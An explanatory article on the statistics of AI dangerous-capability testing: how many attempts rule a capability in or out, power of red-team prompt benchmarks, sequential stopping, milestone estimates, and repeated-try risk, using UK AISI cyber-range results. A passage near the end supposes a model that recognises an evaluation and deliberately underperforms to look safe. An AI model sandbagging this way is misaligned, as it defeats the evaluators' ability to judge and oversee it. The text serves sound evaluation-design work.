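METR calculates the wider kind of interval by repeatedly resampling groups of related tasks, then tasks, then attempts, and recalculating the horizon each time. But an interval for similar tasks means little unless someone has defined "similar". METR (2026) acknowledged in a post on the limits of the measure that the distribution behind its task suite was not very well defined. Evaluators can avoid this problem by first writing down the rules for creating a task and then drawing tasks at random from those the rules allow.

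### A complete estimand for a network test

Suppose evaluators want to rule out that a model can break into small company networks in at least 10% of attempts. They could define the estimand as follows:

- **Population:** All simulated networks that a written specification allows, with 20 to 50 machines, at least one publicly known vulnerability and no published solution. Each permitted network has equal weight.
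- **Treatment:** One named model version without refusal training, with a command line, a fixed list of hacking tools, a fixed prompt, a limit of 24 hours and 10 million tokens (units of text) per attempt, and no human help.
- **Variable:** An attempt succeeds if the model retrieves the contents of a protected file within the limits. Any other result is a failure.
- **Intercurrent events:** An unplanned route into the network counts as a success if it could exist in a real one. If the model exploits the test software, the evaluators close the loophole and repeat all attempts at that task. Crashes that the model causes count as failures. Any remaining refusal counts as a success, since an attacker might get round it and this is the most cautious assumption when ruling a capability out.
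- **Summary measure:** The probability that a single attempt succeeds, averaged over all networks in the population.

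## A network-attack test run ten times: how many attempts rule a capability in or out

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, already runs network attacks similar to the one just defined. In one of its simulated company networks, The Last Ones, a full attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking control of all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 completions in 10 attempts for a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

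### What ten attempts can distinguish

The table gives exact 95% intervals for these results and for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model in April, which failed all ten attempts.

| Model | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| Mythos Preview, older checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |

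An exact interval is calculated from the probability of each possible number of successes, without the bell-curve approximation, which is inaccurate in small samples. For 3 successes in 10 attempts, the lower end is 7% because a model with that success rate would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of tests, and the upper end is 65% because a model with that rate would succeed three or fewer times equally rarely.

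Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two small counts, calculates how often two models with the same success rate would differ by at least as much as the observed gap, given the total number of successes. The result is 37% for the two Mythos Preview checkpoints and 21% for the older checkpoint and Opus 4.6, so by the usual 5% standard neither gap is evidence of a real difference in success rates. The gap between the newer checkpoint and Opus 4.6 meets that standard, because equal models would produce it only 1% of the time. AISI would have needed about 42 attempts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%.

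Other evidence does suggest that the newer checkpoint is better. It completed AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and the older one had never completed it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* also distinguishes an early version of the model from a much stronger April version, and these probably correspond to AISI's two checkpoints.

AISI also counts completed steps. The older checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Step counts contain more information than pass/fail results, but they estimate a different quantity from the success rate. A model that always got stuck at the last step would have a high average and a success rate of zero.

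Ten attempts can be enough to rule a capability in. A model with a 5% success rate would succeed three or more times in ten only about 1% of the time, so the April result shows that Mythos Preview's rate was above 5%. With a threshold of 10%, the same result is inconclusive, because a model exactly at the threshold would do at least as well 7% of the time, though four successes would have been enough.

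### The zero-success bound

Ruling a capability out usually takes more attempts, even if the model never succeeds. Suppose a model with success rate p makes n independent attempts. It fails each one with probability 1 − p, so it fails all of them with probability (1 − p)^n. The zero-success bound is the rate at which this probability equals α, the accepted chance of missing a danger:

(1 − p)^n = α, so p = 1 − α^(1/n)

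If all ten attempts fail, the upper bound on the model's success rate is 26% at an α of 5%. A model that takes over the network in a quarter of attempts would still fail all ten in about 6% of tests.

This bound is one-sided, so the whole 5% chance of error is that the true rate lies above it. The intervals in the table above are two-sided and allow 2.5% at each end, which is why Opus 4.6's interval extends to 31%. Evaluators need to state which kind they use, because a model has to fail 36 attempts in a row to bring the top of a two-sided 95% interval below 10%, but only 29 to bring the one-sided bound below 10%.

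At 95% confidence, the bound is close to 3/n unless n is small, a shortcut known as the rule of three. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, which makes the bound about 1 − e^(−3/n). For ten attempts the rule gives 30% instead of the exact 26%, but for 29 attempts it gives 10.3% instead of 9.8%.

Before Mythos Preview, every model had failed every attempt at The Last Ones. The number of attempts differed between models and between token budgets, so the bounds on their success rates differ too.

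| Models | Tokens per attempt | Attempts | Zero-success bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 | 100 million | 10 | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 100 million | 5 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex | 10 million | 15 | 18% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4o | 10 million | 10 | 26% |

The 18% bound is the lowest, but it applies only to attempts with a tenth of the full budget. AISI found that models kept making progress as they used more tokens, so the success rate at the smaller budget is a different and less cautious estimand. At the full budget, Opus 4.5 could have had a success rate of 45%. AISI presents these results as a record of progress and doesn't claim that any model is below a particular threshold.

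### How many failures are enough

Evaluators can also start from the threshold and solve the same equation for the number of attempts:

n = ln(α) / ln(1 − p)

Engineers use this formula to certify products that must rarely fail. In *Zero-Failure Testing of Binary Classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) applied it to software that estimates customers' ages at shop tills. Mistaking a child for an adult breaks the law, while the opposite mistake only wastes a shop assistant's time, so they required the software to catch every child in the test. To show with 95% confidence that it would miss fewer than 5% of children, they needed 58.4 test images, which they rounded up to 60.

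The table applies the formula to a capability test. The costs are based on AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which puts a 100-million-token attempt by Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 at roughly $85.

| Threshold rate | Attempts with no success, 95% confidence | Cost at $85 each | Attempts with no success, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | $1,200 | 21 |
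| 10% | 29 | $2,500 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | $5,000 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | $25,400 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $254,600 | 4,603 |

When the threshold is small, dividing it by ten requires about ten times as many attempts. Testing for very rare harms can therefore be impractical, but testing against a threshold of 10% or 5% is not. Going from 10 attempts to 29 would add about $1,600 in model costs, which is little compared with the work of building a simulated network. AISI estimates that the same attempt costs only $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so 299 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro would cost about $360.

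These two models are open-weight, so anyone can download and modify them. Their developers can't withdraw them or restore safeguards that users have removed, so a missed danger is permanent. That is a good reason to require 99% confidence before releasing such a model, which for a 10% threshold takes only 15 more attempts than 95% confidence.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. Ivrissimtzis and colleagues treat their numbers as a rule of thumb because some children look older than others. Differences in difficulty matter little if evaluators run one attempt at each of n different tasks. All n attempts are less likely to fail when the tasks vary in difficulty than when they are equally difficult with the same average success rate, so the bound is slightly too cautious for that average. Repeated attempts at one task are a more serious problem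 if the conclusion is meant to cover other tasks.

### Allowing a few successes

A test that allows no successes often flags harmless models. With a threshold of 10%, a model with a true success rate of 2% is well below the line, but it has a 44% chance of succeeding at least once in 29 attempts and causing a false alarm.

Running more attempts under the same rule makes this worse, because each attempt is another chance for a stray success. Evaluators can instead run more attempts and allow a small number of successes, fixing both numbers before they start. *Statistical Model Checking* (2010), an overview of ways to test whether a computer system meets a requirement with sufficient probability, calls this a single sampling plan. In each row below, a model at or above the 10% threshold has at most a 5% chance of being cleared.

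| Successes allowed | Attempts | Power if the true rate is 1% | If 2% | If 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 75% | 56% | 23% |
| 1 | 46 | 92% | 77% | 32% |
| 2 | 61 | 98% | 88% | 41% |
| 3 | 76 | 99% | 93% | 47% |

If the test runs 46 attempts and allows one success, the model with a 2% success rate qualifies 77% of the time. The 17 extra attempts cost about $1,450 at AISI's price per attempt.

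Ivrissimtzis and colleagues accept that a test can legitimately allow some failures, but they think a strict test is clearer when testing takes few resources and is easy to repeat, because an allowance may hide flaws in the test images. A network test has the same ambiguity, since a success might come from a real attack or from a bug in the simulation. A good estimand already excludes successes caused by bugs, so the allowance can cover real successes only. Long attacks also take a fair amount of resources to repeat.

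A capability can be ruled out even after the model has demonstrated it, because the conclusion is about the success rate. One success in 46 attempts shows that the model can do the task but does so less than 10% of the time. If decision-makers would find a single success unacceptable, their threshold is far below 10% and they need one of the longer tests.

### True rates close to the threshold

The last column of that table shows that a model with a 5% rate usually fails to qualify, even when evaluators allow three successes. The closer the true rate is to the threshold, the more attempts they need to tell the two apart. For this reason, *Statistical Model Checking* describes a test with two rates instead of one. In a capability evaluation, the test should almost never clear a model whose rate is at the threshold p₀, and should usually clear one whose rate is at a lower value p₁. If a model's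 rate is between the two, the test gives no assurance of clearing it.

For moderately large samples, this formula gives the approximate number of attempts:

n ≈ [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

The constant 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of missing a danger, and 0.84 to a power of 80%. The square roots measure how much the result of a single attempt varies at each rate. The gap between the two rates is in the denominator and the whole expression is squared, so halving the gap requires roughly four times as many attempts. With a threshold of 20%, the results are:

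| True rate | Attempts for 80% power | Cost at $85 each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 30 | $2,600 |
| 10% | about 83 | $7,100 |
| 15% | about 370 | $31,500 |
| 18% | about 2,400 | $204,000 |

A plan therefore has to state the lower rate it was designed for. If a developer's models keep improving, a design that worked for one model will have less power for the next. Inability arguments hold that a system is safe because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. AISI argues that confidence in such an argument should fall as test results approach the threshold. In a statistical test, this lower confidence appears as more inconclusive results.

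At that point, paying for more attempts may be a poor use of money. A developer could apply the safeguards instead, especially if its next model is likely to cross the threshold anyway.

### Stopping early

A test with a fixed number of attempts can waste some of them. Suppose a 61-attempt test rules out a capability only if the model succeeds at most twice. If the model succeeds in its first three attempts, the other 58 cannot change the result. Evaluators may also want to stop early when a model looks harmless, but that is safe only if they choose the stopping rule before testing begins.

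Suppose evaluators plan 29 attempts with no successes allowed, and the model succeeds once. They extend the test to 46 attempts, where the earlier table allows one success. After a second success they extend it to 61, and after a third to 76. Each step uses a valid row of the table, but a model with a true success rate of 10% now has four chances to pass. The extensions raise its chance of passing from 4.7% to 7.2%, then 9.0%, then 10.3%, and further extensions would raise it more. A developer who wants to release the model therefore has an incentive to ask for another extension after each failure.

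Sequential tests are designed for repeated checks. The classic one is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald published in 1945. As *Sequential Test for Practical Significance* (2025) describes it, researchers calculate the ratio of the data's probabilities under two hypotheses. They stop when the ratio reaches an upper limit A or a lower limit B, and otherwise collect another observation.

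For a threshold of 10% and a harmless rate of 2%, the ratio after n attempts with k successes is:

(0.02 / 0.10)^k × (0.98 / 0.90)^(n − k)

Each failure multiplies the ratio by about 1.09, making the harmless rate more credible. Each success divides it by 5, so one success cancels about 19 failures.

Wald's formulas for the limits are A = (1 − β)/α and B = β/(1 − α), where β is the accepted chance of failing to clear the harmless model. With an α of 5% and a β of 20%, A is 16 and B is 0.21. These values are approximate. According to *Statistical Model Checking*, they guarantee that the two actual error rates add up to no more than the planned total, but one of them may exceed its own limit. Here the chance of clearing a model with a 10% rate is about 5.3%. Evaluators who need a firm 5% limit can set A to 1/α, or 20. They then clear the model at these points:

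| Successes so far | Attempts needed to rule out a 10% rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 56 |
| 2 | 75 |
| 3 | 95 |

This test has about the same power as the fixed 61-attempt test for a model with a 2% success rate. On average, it takes about 48 attempts for that model, 36 for a model that never succeeds, and 24 for a model with a 10% rate. If the ratio falls to 0.21, the evaluators stop without ruling the capability in or out. A success on the first attempt would end the test this way, but it would be weak evidence of a rate above 10%.

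Some tests will run much longer than average, so the plan should set a maximum number of attempts and treat a test that reaches it as inconclusive. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, similarly finds that close comparisons may require almost the full set of questions. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (2026) notes that stopping points vary from run to run, which can make results harder to reproduce. A team that repeats a sequential test should therefore expect to reach the same conclusion more often than it stops after the same number of attempts.

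AISI has published software for a different kind of early stopping. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes the software, optstop, which ends a test once the interval around the estimate narrows to a width the evaluators chose in advance. The questions should come in random order. In nine trials of the method, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question, stopping early would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts and hardly changed the scores.

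A long run of failures can produce a narrow interval before a rare success has had time to appear, and a narrow interval does not by itself show that the success rate is below a threshold. As a safeguard, when a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, Optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target. Suppose the target is 5 percentage points, the interval has 97% probability, and evaluators treat all rates as equally likely beforehand. A model that never succeeds would then need about 70 attempts without the safeguard and about 350 with it. None of the nine trials triggered this safeguard, because the weakest model scored about 5%, but Pilditch tested it separately.

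Optstop uses Bayesian statistics, in which the estimate depends on the data and the prior assumptions but not on why testing stopped. Evaluators still need a fixed stopping rule, because how often they wrongly clear a dangerous model over many tests depends on when they allow themselves to stop.

### Published claims that a capability is absent

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi apply these methods to dangerous capabilities in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper from a 2026 workshop at ICML, a machine-learning conference. They observe that evaluators readily show what a model can do but rarely provide rigorous evidence that it cannot do something at a rate that matters for policy. Their null hypothesis is that the capability is present.

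According to its abstract, the paper derives exact tests and power curves for small samples and proposes a version of Wald's test that needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is truly absent. In the example above, a model that never succeeds needs 36 attempts instead of 61, or 41% fewer, which is consistent with that figure. For a model with a 2% success rate, the reduction is only about 21%, so a plan based on the best case would often allow too few attempts.

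They then applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations were underpowered for the thresholds implied by their policy claims. The abstract does not name the evaluations or the thresholds, so readers cannot tell from it how underpowered the evaluations were. In an extreme case, a ten-attempt test has no power to rule out a 10% success rate, because even ten failures cannot rule out rates up to 26%. Evaluators could have calculated this before running the test.

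Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also cover tests of several capabilities at once. One of the corrections they cover, the Bonferroni correction, divides the accepted error rate by the number of capabilities. With five capabilities, a 5% error rate becomes 1% for each test, and ruling out a 10% success rate when every attempt fails would take 44 attempts per capability instead of 29.

Evaluators need this correction if they publish five separate claims and want at most a 5% chance that any is wrong. They don't need it if they clear a model only when all five tests rule the capability out, because a model that is dangerous in even one respect would still have to pass the test for that capability. However, requiring all five passes makes harmless models harder to clear. A model with a 2% success rate on all five capabilities would pass five independent 61-attempt tests only 52% of the time.

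### A network that two models always broke into

In December 2026, AISI published results for a harder simulated network, Zero Energy, which took five months to build. The earlier networks contained planted weaknesses, but this one had stronger defences and no planned attack route. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026), AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would complete it.

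Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut its twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Very few attempts were needed to rule the capability in. A model with a 10% success rate would succeed twice in a row only 1% of the time, so two straight successes are enough for a 10% threshold, and five are enough for a 50% threshold. Twelve successes in 12 attempts put GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate above 78% with 95% confidence. For GPT-6 Astra, the lower bound is 76% if evaluators leave out the interrupted run and 66% if they count it as a failure. The choice makes little difference here, but it could change the result of a test with a high threshold.

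The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to interpret, because Mathur doesn't give the number of attempts. Even two failures would show that it is less capable than GPT-6.2 Astra on this network. To rule out a 10% success rate, it would have to fail 29 times. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports a median of $168 and 15.4 hours per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that rate, 29 runs would cost about $4,900 and take about 19 days on a single copy of the network. Failed attempts might cost more, since a model that never finishes can keep working until it reaches its limit.

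The test also measured something slightly different from what AISI intended, because a misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The treatment and the tasks therefore differed from the plan, and more attempts would not correct for that. The network also had no human defenders and was much smaller than most real ones. Help Net Security reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation.

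Other features of the test could make the models look weaker than they are. AISI described its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling" (The Jakarta Post, *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026). Better software around the model, a larger budget or human guidance could improve the results. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, although Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that such uplift should be a core measure of AI safety.

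*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on a model's capabilities. The zero-success bound limits only the success rate under the tested setup. Twenty-nine straight failures by GPT-5.6 Sol would rule out a 10% success rate with AISI's software, token budget and starting position, but an attacker with better software could still exceed that rate.

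## Rare harms and a 520-prompt benchmark: when no feasible test is large enough

Some harms matter even at rates far below the 10% threshold of a network test, such as a chatbot giving usable weapons instructions once in 10,000 requests. Evaluators often look for these harms by sending the model a fixed set of adversarial prompts and counting the harmful answers. Kaur (2026) asks how far a clean result, with no harmful answers, should change anyone's beliefs. The paper, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, is a single-author preprint from the security company APIsec. Its mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and easy to check, but it relies on assumed harm rates.

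### The likelihood ratio of a clean result

Kaur compares the hypothesis that the model gives harmful answers at an unsafe rate, p_u, with the hypothesis that it does so at a lower, acceptable rate, p_s. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result at the unsafe rate divided by its probability at the acceptable rate. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way. Evaluators multiply their prior odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio to get their updated odds.

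As in the zero-success bound, a model with harm rate p produces a clean result on n independent prompts with probability (1 − p)^n. The likelihood ratio is therefore:

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]^n

AdvBench, a widely cited public benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the unsafe rate is 0.1% and the acceptable rate is 0.05%, a model has a 59% chance of giving no unsafe responses at the unsafe rate and a 77% chance at the acceptable rate. The ratio of the first chance to the second is 0.77, so a test with no unsafe responses should lower a 50% probability that the model is unsafe to 44%. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, the ratio is 0.07, and the probability should fall from 50% to 7%.

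Kaur also finds that a clean result is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer when the unsafe rate is above about 0.13%. Above about 0.27%, even one harmful answer in 520 favours the acceptable rate, because a model at the unsafe rate would usually give more (about five at a rate of 1%). The comparison concerns only how often the harm occurs, not whether the model can produce it.

### The feasibility boundary

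Evaluators can choose the ratio they need, τ, and solve for the number of prompts:

n ≈ −ln(τ) / (p_u − p_s)

Kaur derives τ from the relative severity of the two possible errors. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release a model only when the odds that it is unsafe are at most 1 to 100. Starting from even odds, that requires a τ of 0.01. The table gives Kaur's figures for the case where the acceptable rate is half the unsafe rate.

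| Unsafe rate | Prompts to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

Kaur assumes that no one could feasibly run more than 100,000 prompts. A test of that size with no failures halves the odds that the model is unsafe only if the unsafe rate is at least about 1.4 in 100,000. For lower rates, Kaur advises evaluators to stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

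The boundary is low because halving the odds is a weak standard. For a hundredfold cut, it rises to about 9 in 100,000. The limit of 100,000 prompts is a judgement, and running a million would lower the boundary tenfold. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular harm, such as help with biological weapons, falls below the boundary, since nobody has reliable figures for the rates.

### The audit of eight test suites

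Kaur then checks eight widely used test suites against these requirements. Seven have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% harm rate with 95% confidence, but none has the roughly 3,000 needed for a 0.1% rate. A model with a 0.1% harm rate would pass StrongREJECT (313 prompts) 73% of the time, AdvBench 59% of the time, and the largest suite, a 2,100-question version of SafetyBench, 12% of the time. For a rate of 1 in 100,000, evaluators would need about 300,000 prompts, more than 140 times as many as the largest suite has.

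The suites are even weaker at showing that one model is safer than another. Their power to detect a drop in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 15% to 59%.

Kaur's audit uses only the number of prompts from each suite and applies the same harm rates to all eight, so it doesn't account for prompt quality. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers directly. XSTest tests whether models refuse harmless requests, and SafetyBench uses multiple-choice questions. Kaur acknowledges these differences but includes both suites because people cite them in support of similar safety claims.

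### How much the answer depends on the assumptions

Kaur usually sets the acceptable rate at half the unsafe one, because 50% is the reduction that safety reports claim most often. Other choices give different likelihood ratios for the same clean result on 520 prompts.

| Acceptable rate | Ratio if the unsafe rate is 0.1% | Ratio if the unsafe rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.59 | 0.005 |
| One tenth of the unsafe rate | 0.63 | 0.009 |
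| Half of the unsafe rate | 0.77 | 0.07 |
| Nine tenths of the unsafe rate | 0.95 | 0.59 |

Kaur's pessimism about rare harms still holds after this check, because even an acceptable rate of zero only halves the number of prompts needed. The favourable result at 1% is less robust and nearly disappears when the two rates are close. Evaluators who chose the acceptable rate after the test could describe the same clean result as almost worthless or as overwhelming evidence, so a plan has to state both rates in advance.

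The formula also assumes that prompts are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template. For such data, Kaur recommends a model in which each family of prompts has its own harm rate. If the 520 prompts came in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, the ratio for a harm rate of 1% against 0.5% would be about 0.28 instead of 0.07.

A similar problem arises when a test collects several answers to each prompt. Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2 covered 328 prompts with five answers each and flagged four prompts, or 1.2%. Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer, which matters more to users because they receive individual answers.

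Finally, the harm rate depends on the scoring rule. A grader who also flags borderline answers will record a higher rate, which may lift a category above the boundary. But the test then estimates how often the model gives borderline answers, so a clean result is evidence about the severe harm only if models that produce it also give borderline answers more often.

### Learning more from each attempt

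Kaur's boundary applies to fixed prompts that rarely succeed even against an unsafe model. A skilled attacker who adapts to the model's answers may succeed much more often. Suppose a campaign of such attacks would succeed 90% of the time against an unsafe model and 10% of the time against an acceptable one. One failed campaign then has a likelihood ratio (unsafe to acceptable) of 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. To get equally strong evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%, evaluators would need about 4,400 fixed prompts.

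Evaluators need to know the campaign's success rates against both models, because if it succeeded 90% of the time against each, its failure would be no evidence at all. They can estimate the higher rate with a positive control, a model they know has the capability, but according to Kaur, developers almost never report the result. They also have to count each campaign as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones.

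Other methods change how evaluators sample the model's text. According to *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), an event with a probability of about 1 in 100,000 may take about a million ordinary samples to estimate reliably. With importance sampling, evaluators draw answers from a distribution in which the event is more common and then correct for the difference. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 importance samples gave much the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones for most StrongREJECT prompts. If that reduction in sample size held for rarer harms, it would lower Kaur's boundary about tenfold.

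*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes multilevel splitting, which expresses a small probability as a product of larger ones. A 1-in-100,000 event might consist of five stages, each with a 1-in-10 chance once the previous stage has occurred. Evaluators can estimate each chance from a modest sample.

### Milestones and expert help

Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied a similar idea to agents in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). They divided a task into milestones, started the model from a prepared state at the beginning of each, and multiplied the estimated success rates. If a model passes each of two milestones 10% of the time, about 90 of 100 full attempts will never reach the second. Starting some runs at the second milestone gives evaluators much more information about it.

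Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, re-examine one of the DeepMind results. Two early Gemini models failed all ten unguided runs at each of the four milestones in a task called "Implement paper". From these 40 failures per model, Phuong and colleagues calculated a 97.5% upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. Getting the same bound from full attempts alone would take about 10,000 failures in a row.

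That saving depends on strong assumptions. The milestones must be the only route to the goal, and the prepared states must be no harder to continue from than the ones the model would reach by itself. Success at different milestones must also not have a hidden common cause. If a model has a 10% chance of finding an approach that solves both milestones, and otherwise solves neither, its true success rate is 10%, but multiplying the two milestone rates gives 1%.

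Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also show that the same failures support different conclusions about repeated attempts. Under their assumptions, the chance of completing the task stays below 1% for at least 169 milestone attempts if every failure sends the model back to the start, but for only 10 if the model keeps its progress.

A 2024 analysis by Højmark and colleagues found that milestone estimates can understate real success rates, which is the dangerous direction of error for evaluators who want to rule out a capability. In tests on ten small tasks, the estimates were mostly accurate when a run counted only if the model passed every milestone in order. When any correct final answer counted, the observed success rate was outside the 97.5% interval for seven of the ten tasks, because models had guessed, skipped steps or taken routes the designers hadn't expected.

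For milestones the model never passed, Phuong and colleagues used expert-guided selection. At each step, the model proposed several actions, and an expert picked the highest-ranked one that would make progress. Picking the action in position i counted as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, and each bit halved the estimated chance of success. Even the top action counts as one bit, so ten trivial steps reduce the estimate to about 1 in 1,000. The method gave an estimate of 0.4% for one simple task that a model completed in 96% of full runs. Its score is therefore not usable as a success rate, though the method may show where a model needs help.

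Milestones are still useful for interpreting failures. In *Beyond End-to-End Success* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash seemed poor at reusing a state from earlier in a security task, but the checkpoints showed that it had largely failed to reach that state.

### What every bound takes for granted

As in the network tests, any bound from a clean result holds only for the elicitation method the evaluators used. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites Apollo Research's observation that models that fail without tools or supporting software often succeed with a better setup.

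The bound also depends on the tasks. Kaur compared AdvBench and another benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, and real attacks may resemble the benchmark prompts more closely than the queries do. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks that could be used to test this.

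Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that regulators should require developers to state and defend such assumptions. Developers would have to argue that they had considered every relevant threat, that a model that fails the test tasks would also fail the real ones, and that the testers had brought out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers could potentially justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but they see no clear way to justify them for a model acting on its own, which might find ways to cause harm that humans miss.

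A failed campaign is much weaker evidence of safety if the model may be deliberately underperforming. Suppose the campaign described earlier succeeds against 90% of unsafe reference models, but an unsafe model under test would recognise the evaluation and hold back, lowering the chance of success to 20%. If the campaign would succeed against an acceptable model 10% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a failed campaign is 0.89 instead of 0.11. Evaluators who relied on the reference models would think they had strong evidence of safety when they had almost none.

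### How insensitive tests bias the estimate

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, model what happens when tests often miss what a model can do. They place danger on a scale from 0 to 10 and take the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. The model assumes no false positives, so the estimate can only be too low. If the tests have a constant sensitivity k and the true danger level is D, the chance that the estimate is below some level y is:

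exp(−k(D − y))

Once D is well above zero, the estimate is too low by 1/k on average. Bova and colleagues compare two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other, and their results imply values of 2 and 0.5 for k. The more sensitive tests therefore underestimate danger by about half a point and the less sensitive tests by about two points. A model at level 7 would typically score about 5 on the less sensitive tests.

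If the danger threshold is level 5, the less sensitive tests have just under a 10% chance of failing to detect that models have crossed it by the time danger reaches level 10. If sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody has funded harder tests, that chance rises to 40%. For the more sensitive tests it is only about 10%, because they usually detect the crossing before danger reaches level 6.

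These numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues expect some of their assumptions to fail in practice, since real tests produce false positives and danger has more than one dimension. They did not apply the model to real evaluations from Apollo Research and METR, because they found it hard to infer the tests' sensitivity from the published results.

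## From one attempt to many: what a persistent actor can achieve

The bounds described so far apply to the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Attackers who fail can often try again, and many need only one success. A plan for testing a dangerous capability therefore has to state how many attempts an attacker would have and how much total risk across those attempts is acceptable.

### Converting a single-attempt rate

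As in the zero-success bound, k independent tries with success probability p all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An actor with a 1% success rate per try has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. Evaluators can convert both ends of an interval in the same way. GPT-5.5 completed the simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval from 7% to 65% for its success rate per try. For an actor with five tries at the same network, the interval for at least one success is 29% to more than 99%.

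The conversion also applies to the zero-success bound. If all n attempts fail, the upper bound on the risk over k tries is 1 − α^(k/n), where α is the accepted chance of missing a danger. With α = 0.05, the bound after 29 failures is just under 10% for one try but 64% for ten. When k equals n, the bound is 95% whatever the value of n, so a test with no successes provides very little reassurance about an actor who can try as often as the evaluators did.

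For planning, evaluators can choose the highest acceptable risk over k tries, r, and solve for the number of attempts:

n = k × ln(α) / ln(1 − r)

To show with 95% confidence that an actor has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries, evaluators need about 5,840 attempts without a success. At the $85 that AISI estimated for one network attack, this would cost almost $500,000. The table shows how the required number of attempts changes with the acceptable risk.

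| Tries available to the actor | Clean attempts for a risk below 5% | Below 20% | Below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 14 | 5 |
| 10 | 585 | 135 | 44 |
| 100 | 5,841 | 1,343 | 433 |
| 1,000 | 58,404 | 13,426 | 4,322 |

### When targets differ

The formula can mislead if p is an average over different targets. Suppose a model always breaks into a tenth of networks and never into the rest. Its average success rate is 10%, so the formula gives a 65% chance of at least one success in ten tries. But ten tries at one randomly chosen network still have only a 10% chance of getting in, because repetition doesn't help against a network the model can never enter.

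The next table compares four sets of targets with the same average rate.

| Success rates across targets | 1 try | 10 tries at one target | 100 tries at one target |
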